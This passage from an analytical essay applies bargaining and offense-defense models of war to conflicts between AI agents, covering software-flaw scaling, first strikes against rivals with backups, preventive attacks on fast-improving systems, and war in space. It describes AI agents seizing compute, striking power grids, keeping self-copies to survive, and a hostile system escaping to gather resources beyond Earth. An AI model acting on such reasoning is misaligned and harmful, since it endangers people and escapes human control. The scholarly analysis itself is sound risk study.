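If both fighters are AI systems, the symmetry returns, because each has chips, backups and power supplies that the other could attack. The two could agree to spare each other's backups or the factories that both need, but such an agreement may not protect people. Goldstein doesn't consider this case, but by the same argument, the agents would probably choose limits that protect what they value. Two agents that wanted to preserve the chips might forbid attacks on them but permit attacks on the power grid. For people who depend on the grid, that could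 be worse than a war in which the agents bombed remote data centers.

People would benefit from limits on the fighting if each agent had human allies it wanted to keep. For example, two agents allied with different countries could each spare the cities of the other's ally. People might also benefit by accident if the agents agreed not to attack power plants that both agents used.

Goldstein's remedies for war between humans and AI could also help protect humans when AI systems fight each other. One is to give AI systems a separate territory, such as Antarctica, which would also keep some of the fighting away from cities. Another adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that states publish "price lists" for military actions. Goldstein's list would match each human city with a computing cluster that an AI would lose if it destroyed the city. Humans could apply such a list to both sides,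 as long as they could identify which agent had destroyed a city and could still destroy its cluster.

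## When attack beats defense, and when victory is decisive

In the bargaining model, A's chance of winning is a fixed number, p. In a real conflict it depends on how heavily each side has armed and on how far circumstances favor the attacker. Economists describe this with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's arms into a chance of winning. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, use a simple one:

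p = mX / (mX + Y).

Here X is the attacker's arms, Y is the defender's, and p is the attacker's chance of winning. The offense-defense balance, m, measures how much technology and circumstances favor the attacker for given levels of arms. The defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance if m is 3, while the attacker needs three times the defender's if m is 1/3.

| m | Attacker's chance with equal arms | Attacker's chance with twice the defender's arms |
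|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% |

For digital agents, arms could include drones, interceptors and computing time spent looking for software flaws. The value of m would depend on factors such as software quality and the distance between the two sides, and it can differ between pairs of rivals. Bressler and colleagues point out that the English Channel made it harder for France and Britain to attack each other than it was for France and Germany.

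### Easy, cheap and decisive attacks

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that wars become more likely when technology and geography make attacks "less costly and more effective", in the words of Fearon's 1990s paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. An attack can have one of these properties without the other, and people often add a third, that the attack decides the war.

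- An attack is easy if it is likely to succeed against a defender with similar arms, which means that m is high.
- A fight is cheap if the two sides together lose little by it, which means that C is low.
- A victory is decisive if the winner keeps the whole stake and the loser cannot come back.

Easier attack raises the attacker's chance of winning, so it moves the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Smaller losses from fighting narrow that range. Decisiveness changes what a victory is worth. Suppose two AI systems are fighting over machines worth 100. One kind of attack succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the loser takes the machines back after a tenth of their useful life. That attack is worth 9 before subtracting losses from the fighting. An attack that succeeds only 30 percent of the time but removes the rival for good is worth 30.

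The botnets that fought over cameras and routers could take a device easily and with few resources, but another program could take it from them within hours. Ukraine's drones easily reached Yandex's data centers and destroyed a lot, but the company stayed in business. A surprise nuclear strike might be easy to carry out and still leave the attacker worse off.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton (2017) thinks the balance between attack and defense is meaningful only for a particular operation with a particular goal against a particular adversary. Slayton therefore rejects the common claim that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace as a whole. An organization that manages complex technology well finds both attack and defense easier, so a high success rate may reflect the attacker's competence more than any general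 advantage of attack.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

In the contest function above, only the ratio of arms matters, so p stays the same if both sides double their spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this is often wrong. Its simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but a wall that covers the whole border may be very hard to overcome. Doubling the defender's spending can therefore make the defense much more than twice as effective.

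They apply the idea to software with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so as long as neither A nor D exceeds N, it can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers are:

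| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further investment helps the defender, who has fewer left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

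An attacker that needs only one flaw to get in can keep the advantage long after the number of usable flaws has begun to fall. Suppose the two sides search for the 100 flaws independently. When each finds 90 percent of them, the attacker is almost certain to have at least one it can use. When each finds 99 percent, the attacker's chance is still 63 percent, and it falls to about 10 percent only when each finds 99.9 percent.

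The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. A digital agent that rewrites its own software every week would keep adding them, so it would reach the safe end of the table only if it found flaws faster than it made them. The defender benefits at every level of effort when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is likely if they use similar AI models.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of an attacker's force, and only the force beyond twice the defender's strength at a point breaks through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its force on as few points as possible. With two units on each side, 1.2 units break through. With four on each side, 0.8 units break through, and with five, none do.

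This turn occurs when a point with full defenses is safe and the defender can give every point full defenses. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors are inaccurate and get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, firing two at each missile lets 4 percent through. That is an average of 0.4 hits from a salvo of 10 and 40 from a salvo of 1,000. To keep the average below one hit against the larger salvo, the defender needs five interceptors for each missile. Adding missiles and interceptors in proportion therefore favors the attacker.

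Enough defensive drones might close off the air around a building, since they could hover there, coordinate with each other and stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Whether cheaper drones make a data center safer or more exposed depends largely on whether such a defense works.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and hacking, applies this argument to organizations whose security lags behind. The later part of the curve, which favors defense, may help them little, because a flaw that others have already fixed stays open on their machines until they install the fix. A digital agent that runs on computers it doesn't maintain would have the same problem.

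Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the early part of the curve, where more searching helps attackers. The PHP flaws and the hundreds of errors Claude found in software libraries suggest that defenders still had many flaws left to find. OpenAI's models also broke into AISI's hardened test network without needing a planted weakness.

There is less evidence for the later part of the prediction. The machine-checked proofs of software libraries show that a defender can rule out some kinds of flaw altogether, which is what saturation requires, but they cover a small share of the software in use. Nobody has tested the prediction directly by giving attacker and defender more and more computing power on the same system and recording who wins at each level. The record so far matches what the model predicts for low investment, but it doesn't show when the advantage shifts to the defender, or whether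 it ever does for a large system that keeps changing.

*Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, stresses a different problem, the number of attacks. It argues that as models improve, the expected cost of a successful break-in falls, so attackers make more attempts. The defender must review every change and investigate every alert, however weak the attack behind it.

Layers of defense can offset much of this burden. Suppose an attempt has to get past four independent barriers, each of which stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it. One attempt in 10,000 gets through. Each further barrier offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, so two more would offset a hundredfold increase. This calculation doesn't hold if one flaw opens several barriers at once, or if the attacker learns enough from its failures to get past each barrier more often.

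*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists as an advantage for attackers that they need only one success, and as an advantage for defenders that an attacker must get past all the defenses. Both are true, because an attacker can choose any route but must get through every barrier on it. Adding machines creates more routes, while adding layers of defense makes each route harder, so an agent that grows quickly could become easier to attack even while it spends more on security.

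### Why peace gives way to war as attack gains the advantage

Bressler and colleagues argue that a very large advantage for attackers can be better than a moderate one. In their view, the usual claim that an advantage for attackers makes everyone worse off holds only up to a point.

The model has two identical states, each with resources worth 1 in every period. Each state chooses what share of its resources to spend on arms, which produce nothing, then sees the other's choice and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they divide some disputed issues and play again in the next period. A war permanently eliminates one state, and the winner takes the disputed issues and the loser's territory and never has to arm again.

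Let s be the share that each spends on arms in peace, g the value of the disputed issues in each period, V the total value of winning a war, and δ the weight a state gives the next period compared with the present one. Peace can last only if it is worth at least as much as the best attack that either could prepare. For every share x that an attacker might spend on arms,

(1 − s + g/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 − x + V × mx / (mx + s).

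The left side is the value of a permanent armed peace. The right side is what a state has left in the period when it arms for war, plus its chance of winning times the value of victory. As m rises, attack becomes more promising, so each state must spend more to deter the other. That spending lowers the value of peace, which makes attack even more tempting. Beyond some value of m, no level of arms keeps the peace.

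In the fullest version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each costing k. An operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), and the war then continues. The average number of operations is therefore (m + 1)/m, which is four when m is 1/3, two when m is 1 and 1.1 when m is 10. The expected cost of the war is k(m + 1)/m. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its argument uses the correct relationship, in which wars get cheaper as m rises.)

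Suppose, for example, that the issues are worth 0.2 in each period, δ is 0.9, the winner values the loser's territory as much as its own, and each operation lowers the winner's payoff by 0.15 in every period from then on. If neither state ever armed or fought, each would receive a total value of 11.

| m | Result | Share of resources spent on arms | Average operations in a war | Average value to each side |
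|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | peace | 0% | 11 | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | peace | 5% | 5 | 10.5 |
| 0.33 | peace | 17% | 4 | 9.3 |
| 0.375 | peace | 35% | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | war | 100% | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | war | 100% | 2 | 8.5 |
| 3 | war | 100% | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| 100 | war | 18% | 1.0 | 10.1 |

When defense is very strong, a war would last so long that it would not be worth fighting even for a state certain to win, so states need no arms. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and think it may hold today between countries with nuclear weapons. As attack gets easier, states spend more of the gains from peace on arms, until peace collapses. As attack gets easier still, welfare rises again. Welfare therefore follows a U-shaped curve, highest when defense is strong, lower when attack is strong and lowest in between.

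Welfare rises on the right side of the curve because wars get shorter and, eventually, smaller. When the two sides have equal arms, 1 percent more arms raises a state's chance of winning by about m/(m + 1)² percentage points. This increase is 0.25 points when m is 1 but only 0.01 when m is 100, where a state gains little by building a bigger force.

Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon's campaigns. In central Europe, where his troops could live off the land and move fast, Napoleon attacked with the army he already had. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months, then invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was harder to attack, so he spent half a year assembling 685,000 men, and most of them died, deserted or were captured.

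The lowest point of the curve need not be at m = 1. In the example, peace fails while an attacker still needs more than two and a half times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. The prize is so large that a state can gain by putting everything it has into one attack.

A more serious limitation for digital agents is that the model uses a single number, m, to set how easy, how costly and how decisive attacks are. Bressler and colleagues assume this link based on earlier writing about wars between states, and it may not hold for rivals that keep backups. Suppose m is 3 but three quarters of operations end in stalemate, because the loser restores itself from a copy and fights on. With the other numbers unchanged, the average value to each side is 7.0, lower than anywhere in the table. The agents still go to war because attacking is easy, but their wars lack the quick end that was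 supposed to limit the losses.

The averages also hide the fact that the loser gets nothing after the war. A risk-averse agent would mind this far more than the model's risk-neutral states do. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a similar argument by Fearon, that easier attack on land could make leaders less willing to start a war because the outcome becomes more of a gamble.

### When an armed peace costs more than a war

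A settlement in the basic bargaining model costs nothing to keep. Suppose instead that the two sides must go on arming to deter each other, and that this will cost them R in total, as a share of the stake, over the whole future. A decisive war would make the arms unnecessary. In peace they have only 1 − R to divide. A still refuses anything below p − c_A, and B refuses anything below 1 − p − c_B, so the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting has a width of

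(1 − R) − (1 − C) = C − R.

If a war would use up 10 out of 100 and the armed peace uses up 4, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war is 6 wide. If the armed peace uses up 15, no division is better for both than war, even though they know each other's strength exactly. In this case, low losses from fighting directly cause war because of Powell's third obstacle, the expense of the deal itself.

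For digital agents, R could be large. An agent that kept half its data centers idle as a reserve against strikes would lose half its output for as long as the threat lasted. Most of the estimates of C for a single exchange of strikes were well below that. Other precautions, such as keeping a backup on a disconnected disk, take very few resources, and an agent that could rely on those would have much less reason to end the standoff by force.

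War saves R only if victory is decisive and no other threat remains. An agent that eliminates one of nine rivals still has to guard against the other eight, so it might keep nearly all its defenses. The argument is strongest when there are exactly two powerful agents.

Two historical cases offer some support. German military spending rose from 1 percent of national income in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and many cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935. Bressler and colleagues cite the historian Adam Tooze, who concluded that by then war had become the logical consequence of the preparations, though Hitler had wanted conquest from the start. After the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified his country in 1590, he had a quarter of a million experienced soldiers with nothing to do. He had promised his allies new lands, and in 1592 he invaded Korea.

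The paper's examples of a decisive war whose benefits outweighed the damage come from Japan and China. Japan went through more than a century of civil war while castles were hard to take. Siege cannons and permanent armies then let three successive rulers unite it, and a long peace began after 1600. In China, the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years, ending a period of war that had lasted more than two centuries. These cases show that peace and prosperity can follow a decisive war. But they were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, and unification also brought roads, common standards and a single government, so not all of the later prosperity came from saving on arms.

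If the two sides could disarm together or merge, that would still be a better way to save R than war, because they would avoid both costs. Bressler and colleagues rank a voluntary federation above conquest, as the *Federalist Papers* did in urging the American states to unite. Bressler and colleagues add that such mergers often fail because neither side can trust the other to keep sharing power.

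### Short wars that became long

Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. They list six invasions that the attacker expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition: Japan's of Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary's of Serbia in 1914, Japan's of China in 1937, Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941, North Korea's of South Korea in 1950 and Iraq's of Iran in 1980. The 1592 invasion, which Hideyoshi launched as a way out of an expensive peace, lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

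A small chance of a long war can be enough to make an attack a mistake. Suppose an armed peace will cost 10 and a short war would cost 5, so war looks like the cheaper choice. If there is a one in five chance that the war drags on and costs 40, its expected cost is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12,

and the two sides would have done better to keep paying for the peace.

The balance can also change during the fighting, because the losing side learns. In 1915, the Allied offensives on the Western Front gained almost nothing, but by 1918 both sides had found ways to break through. The Soviet Union lost four million soldiers in the second half of 1941 but had enough territory left to regroup and build deeper defenses. France fell in 1940 before its army could adapt. The outcome depended on whether the defender survived the first attack long enough to change its methods.

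A digital agent could adapt much faster than an army, perhaps within hours, but its attacker would be fast too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* distinguishes between the tactical level, where cyber conflict moves at the speed of the network, and the operational and strategic levels, where it is slower. An attacker might take over thousands of machines in a minute and then need weeks to search for copies of its rival. During those weeks, the rival could recover from a copy on a disconnected disk if someone ran it again, much as the land east of Moscow gave the Soviet Union room to recover.

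### Matter and energy beyond Earth

Nearly all the matter and energy that AI systems could one day fight over lies beyond Earth. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked who would win a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and have invented everything useful that physics allows. Wiblin presents Millidge's analysis in a 2026 video for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Millidge assumes known physics, without wormholes or faster-than-light travel, and places the galaxies only 2.5 million light years apart, which helps the attacker. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a large advantage against all three weapons that could work at such distances.

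An attacker could combine the output of many stars into a laser beam that delivers about 10³⁵ watts to one point. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long to arrive. It could hit stars, planets and anything else on a predictable path, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random.

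**Fast projectiles.** An object moving near the speed of light can carry sensors and steer toward a moving target. But the light from its launch arrives first, so the defender has time to see it coming. A projectile that travels L light years at a fraction β of the speed of light gives L(1/β − 1) years of warning. At 90 percent of light speed over 2.5 million light years, that is about 280,000 years, close to the 250,000 that Wiblin gives. A weak push from a laser is enough to make the projectile miss, and it takes far less energy than the launch did.

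An invasion fleet has to slow down to stop at its target. While braking, its engines would shine toward the defender for thousands of years, and the fleet would have to carry the fuel for braking all the way. On arrival, it would face a defender with its whole industry close by.

A cautious defender would therefore scatter its machines among billions of moving habitats, watch the space around its galaxy and keep hidden weapons for retaliation. Wiblin quotes Millidge, who compares attacking such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The attacker would probably use up more resources than it could capture. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker that wants to destroy the other side as an end in itself.

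The most obvious objection is that a laser gives no warning. The first sign of the attack arrives with the beam, so a defender cannot wait for danger before dispersing and has to stay dispersed all the time. Wiblin says this is somewhat less efficient than building around stars, which makes it another form of armed peace. If dispersal permanently reduced each side's output by a fifth, R would be 0.2, and both would gain from an agreement that let them build around stars safely.

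Better projectiles would also weaken the defense. At 99.9 percent of light speed, the warning falls from about 280,000 years to 2,500, which is still long enough to respond if the defender's sensors detect the launch. Stealth could shorten it further. Wiblin concedes that nobody knows whether a civilization could coordinate lasers across a galaxy, and a technology that nobody has thought of could favor either side. The case is a thought experiment about a war that nobody can observe, but it rests mainly on distance and empty space, which makes it more reliable than a forecast about particular weapons.

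An attacker might also never be sure it had won. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) reports the view of Janne Korhonen, an economics student who had written on interstellar strategy. Korhonen argued that aliens would be unwise to attack Earth unless they were certain to destroy all of humanity, because a few survivors could multiply, learn from the attacker's technology and strike back, perhaps joined by neighboring civilizations. This reasoning is stronger for digital agents, since one surviving copy with a small factory might be enough to rebuild and retaliate.

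### Why short distances favor the attacker

The defender's advantage shrinks as the two sides get closer together. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that spreading out makes a civilization hard to hit, but that in Earth orbit "everything is close" and lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. He concludes that war looks unlikely only at some scales.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a target changes its speed by one kilometer per second just after the attacker's last look, and ignore gravity. The distance by which a laser misses depends on how old the attacker's information is when the beam arrives:

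| Distance to the target | Age of the information | Distance by which the beam misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (a neighboring galaxy) | 5 million years | 17 light years |
| 4 light years (a nearby star) | 8 years | 250 million kilometers |
| 10 light minutes (roughly Earth to Mars) | 20 minutes | 1,200 kilometers |
| 15,000 kilometers (within Earth orbit) | 0.1 seconds | 100 meters |

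A data center cannot move, and anyone with satellite pictures can find it. As long as digital agents on Earth run on hardware that stays in place, attacks on that hardware will be fairly easy. But an agent can move its copies between machines, so whether an attack is decisive will depend on which copies survive and who helps them find new machines.

Planets are hard to defend against an enemy in space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which one of several superintelligent AI systems is hostile, escapes, and gathers resources beyond Earth. It could then attack Earth with a laser beam wider than the planet or steer an asteroid into it. The essay argues that AI systems whose owners keep them on Earth could not stop this, so a defender would have to go into space too. The argument assumes that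 nobody notices or interferes while the hostile system builds. That is a strong assumption for the early years, when the system would have little to defend itself with and Earth would be full of rivals with telescopes and rockets.

If Millidge is right, whoever settles a distant galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin infers that a fairly short period of settlement would permanently decide who owns most of the universe's resources. Every AI system that humans have built would start from the same planet, where it could reach its rivals in a fraction of a second, so a fight on Earth could be decisive in a way that a later one could not.

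War could also look like a very small loss to a patient agent. Suppose a war wrecked every data center on Earth and delayed the settlement of space by ten years. A perfectly patient agent that expected to use what it settled for a billion years would lose about a hundred-millionth of what was at stake. Distance could let two such agents keep the peace without trusting each other once each had reached its own galaxy, but they would first have to get through the years when both were still on Earth.

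## Striking first, and striking before a rival grows

The basic bargaining model assumes that A's chance of winning doesn't depend on who starts the fight and doesn't change over time. Both assumptions are doubtful for digital agents. A surprise attack over a network may succeed where an expected one would fail, and an AI system that improves quickly may be much stronger in a year. If either assumption fails, two agents can know each other's strength exactly, see a division that both prefer to fighting, and still fight because one of them would gain by breaking the deal.

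### The first-strike condition

Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Both would like a truce, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings often help selfish parties cooperate, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the truce.

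To put this into the model, let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. The difference between them is the first-strike advantage. A expects p_f − c_A from attacking, so it keeps the peace only if its share x is larger than that. B wins with probability 1 − p_s when it attacks first, so it keeps the peace only if 1 − x > 1 − p_s − c_B, which means x < p_s + c_B. A share that satisfies both exists only if p_f − c_A < p_s + c_B, or

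p_f − p_s < C.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first (p_f) and 0.4 if B does (p_s). If fighting has a total cost of 0.3, split evenly, neither side gains by attacking as long as A's share is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the total cost is 0.1, each side needs a share of at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, so no division satisfies both. A settlement is therefore possible only if the total cost exceeds the first-strike advantage, p_f − p_s = 0.2, whereas in the basic model any positive cost is enough.

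Powell stresses that even in the second case there are divisions both sides prefer to war. An even split gives each 0.5, while a war that both start at once gives each only 0.45 on average. The split fails because each could get 0.55 by attacking while the other kept its word. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake, no division holds if

(p_f − p_s)(1 − d) > d.

With the same odds as before, that happens whenever fighting destroys less than a sixth of the stake.

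People also use "offensive advantage" for situations where this problem doesn't arise. Fearon shows that if attacking first only reduces the attacker's losses, without improving its odds of winning, the range of workable deals narrows but never disappears. If technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemates rarer, war can even become less tempting to a side that cares most about survival.

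When the condition holds, peace can still depend on how much each side fears the other. Take the case with a total cost of 0.3 and an even split, and suppose that the odds are even if both attack at once:

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A gets 0.50 | A gets 0.25 |
| A attacks | A gets 0.45 | A gets 0.35 |

A does better to attack if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B is about to. If the total cost were 0.22, some division would still keep the peace, but a 9 percent chance of attack would be enough to make A strike. Fearon thinks two states would probably manage to talk each other out of such fears, and cites Powell's earlier argument that rational enemies would not frighten each other into war this way. Digital agents could talk as quickly as they could attack, but an agent planning a surprise attack would send the same reassuring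 messages as a peaceful one.

History suggests that a first-strike advantage rarely causes war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon concludes that the advantage mostly aggravates other causes of war by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

### Surprise attacks over a network

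Fast, cheap cyberattacks make the condition harder to meet, partly because they lower C. If a fight costs each side only 1 percent of the stake, as in some of the earlier examples, then C is 0.02, and a first-strike advantage of more than two percentage points rules out every deal.

Striking first probably brings a larger advantage in conflict between AI systems. The side that strikes first can exploit flaws it secretly knows about in its rival's software before the rival finds and fixes them, and it may disable the machines the rival would have used to strike back. Powell notes that a side that keeps bargaining gives its rival the next chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

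Backups can shrink the advantage. Suppose a surprise attack wins outright if it destroys all the victim's backups, and otherwise leads to a fight at even odds. If b is the chance of destroying them all, then p_f = b + (1 − b)/2 and p_s = (1 − b)/2, so the first-strike advantage is exactly b. With the 90 percent chance of finding each backup from the earlier example, the numbers are:

| Backups on each side | First-strike advantage |
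|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.015 |

If the total cost of fighting were 0.02, 38 backups on each side would be enough to leave some room for a deal. A digital agent could easily make that many copies of itself.

The assumption of even odds after a failed first strike is generous, though, because an agent that had lost most of its machines would be much weaker than its attacker, even if it still had plenty of copies. If its chance of winning were then only 20 percent, the first-strike advantage would be at least 0.6 however many backups each side kept. An agent therefore has to disperse its machines as well as its copies, which takes far more resources.

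The ability to retaliate makes a deal easier to sustain by raising the attacker's cost. In the earlier case, with p_f = 0.6, p_s = 0.4 and a cost of 0.05 to each side, no deal would hold. If either side, when attacked, had an even chance of surviving long enough to destroy attacker's hardware worth 0.3, the expected cost of attacking would rise from 0.05 to 0.2, and any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 would keep the peace. The means of retaliation must survive the first strike, so weapons that depend on the same network as the victim's other machines would add little.

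RAND recommends a similar approach for the United States, called AGI Rideout, which it modeled on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

### When a rival is growing

A side can also gain by attacking before its rival grows stronger. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared the growth of Russia's army. Fearon argues that a declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

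A simple model shows when such a preventive attack is worthwhile. The whole future is worth 1, of which the present period accounts for 1 − δ and all later periods together for δ. The declining side would win a war with probability p_1 now and p_2 later. A war costs the declining side c_D and the rising side c_R, as shares of all the value remaining when it starts. The winner keeps everything from then on.

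Attacking now is worth p_1 − c_D to the declining side. To prevent the attack, the rising side can give up everything the stake produces in the current period, which is worth 1 − δ. It can also promise a generous share of later periods, but it has no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining side's later share therefore depends on which side then keeps the savings from avoiding war.

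Suppose first that the rising side keeps all of them. It will offer its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, p_2 − c_D. Peace then requires

(1 − δ) + δ(p_2 − c_D) ≥ p_1 − c_D,

which simplifies to

p_1 − δp_2 ≤ (1 − δ)(1 + c_D).

Fearon's 1995 paper contains the same condition in different notation, and Liu and Wen's *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* derives it for trade wars between countries.

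Now suppose the declining side gets the savings. The rising side then receives only what it could get by fighting, so the declining side keeps p_2 + c_R, and peace requires

(1 − δ) + δ(p_2 + c_R) ≥ p_1 − c_D.

This is Powell's setup, in which the declining side makes the offers. When both sides are very patient (δ close to 1), the condition becomes p_1 − p_2 ≤ c_D + c_R, so they stay at peace if the loss of power is no larger than the total cost of fighting. Powell states the result for a war that destroys a fraction d of the stake: very patient sides fight if (p_1 − p_2)(1 − d) > d. Substituting c_D = p_1·d and c_R = (1 − p_2)d into the condition above gives the same threshold.

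For example, let δ be 0.9 and suppose that the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3:

| Cost to each side | Who keeps the later savings | Most the declining side can get in peace | Value of attacking now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | rising side | 0.235 | 0.45 | attack |
| 0.15 | declining side | 0.505 | 0.45 | peace |
| 0.02 | rising side | 0.352 | 0.58 | attack |
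| 0.02 | declining side | 0.388 | 0.58 | attack |

If the rising side keeps the savings, raising the cost from 0.02 to 0.15 only reduces the gain from attacking from 0.228 to 0.215. A costlier war makes attacking less attractive now, but it also lets the rising side offer worse terms later, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the declining side keeps the savings, a cost of about 0.12 to each side is enough to prevent the attack, compared with 0.23 if they split the savings equally.

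Even in the unfavorable case, a sufficiently destructive war would deter an attack. The formula assumes that the rising side can keep worsening its offer as war becomes more costly, but it cannot offer less than nothing. In the example, its offer reaches zero when c_D is 0.3. Any further cost counts fully against attacking, and attacking is no longer worthwhile once c_D reaches 0.5.

### AI systems that improve quickly

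The speed of the change can matter more than its size. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but in ten steps of 0.03, one per period. If war costs each side 0.02, peace now holds at every step, whichever side keeps the savings, because the rising side has time to compensate its rival as it grows. Powell derives the general rule that patient sides fight when power shifts by more in a single period than they could together save by avoiding war.

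AI systems might grow much faster than states. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, argues that a small lead could expand rapidly once one group automates AI research. Hacking ability has already risen abruptly from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest test network, but the later GPT-6 Astra did in every completed run.

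The faster the balance of power shifts, the less a rising agent can give the declining one before the shift happens. If two agents look 20 years ahead and weight every month equally, one month's output is worth about 0.4 percent of the total. Suppose the declining agent would win a fight now with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.02 of the total. If the rising agent keeps what is saved by not fighting later, the declining agent will fight now even if its chance of winning would fall by only 0.2 percentage points within the month. If the declining agent keeps those savings, it will accept a drop of up to about 4 points, which is roughly the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

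A rising agent might avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. An agent that had improved its software could share the improvement with its rival, since software is easy to copy, or hand over enough chips to keep each side's odds of winning unchanged. It would have to do so before the balance of power shifted, and the rival would have to be able to check that what it received was genuine.

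Liu and Wen describe another way to avoid war, in which the rising side keeps the stake small until the dangerous period is over. Their example is trade barriers, which reduce what a country could win in a trade war. Suppose a barrier halves the value of the stake, and the rising side can remove it later, but a war would make it permanent. With the numbers above and a cost of 0.02, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.28. Waiting is worth up to 0.05 in the present period and 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252 afterwards, a total of 0.302, so attacking is no longer the better choice. A growing AI system could do something similar by locking part of its hardware so that a captor could never use it. This wastes some of the hardware's value for a while, but less than a war might.

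A promise not to grow, or to pay compensation later, would be simpler if the other side could believe it. Clifton warns that early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make such promises credible. An agent in a close race might also not have time to design a more transparent successor.

Power can shift inside an agent too. Powell describes a state with two factions, in which the ruling faction prefers war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose the program that controls an AI system gets 80 percent of the system's resources, and would get 20 percent if another program replaced it. The controlling program has a 50 percent chance of staying in control after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory, and the system has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. The program then prefers war to any settlement the system's rival would accept,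 unless fighting destroys more than about 22 percent of the stake.

The working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, studies the separate question of whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some reasons to doubt that they would. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence would probably dismiss it as science fiction, and they would hardly go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. There is also a precedent for restraint. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower seems to have considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it built a large nuclear force, but the United States did not attack. AI systems might be less complacent than politicians because they would better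 understand what a rival's progress meant for them.

### Computing power as a prize that adds to strength

Chips are valuable in themselves and also useful in a conflict. An agent that gives up some of its chips to avoid a fight is weaker in the next dispute, so it might expect each concession to lead to another and prefer to fight right away.

That fear is only partly justified. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it already holds. As long as that chance changes smoothly with territory, they never fight. One side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other prefers conceding to fighting.

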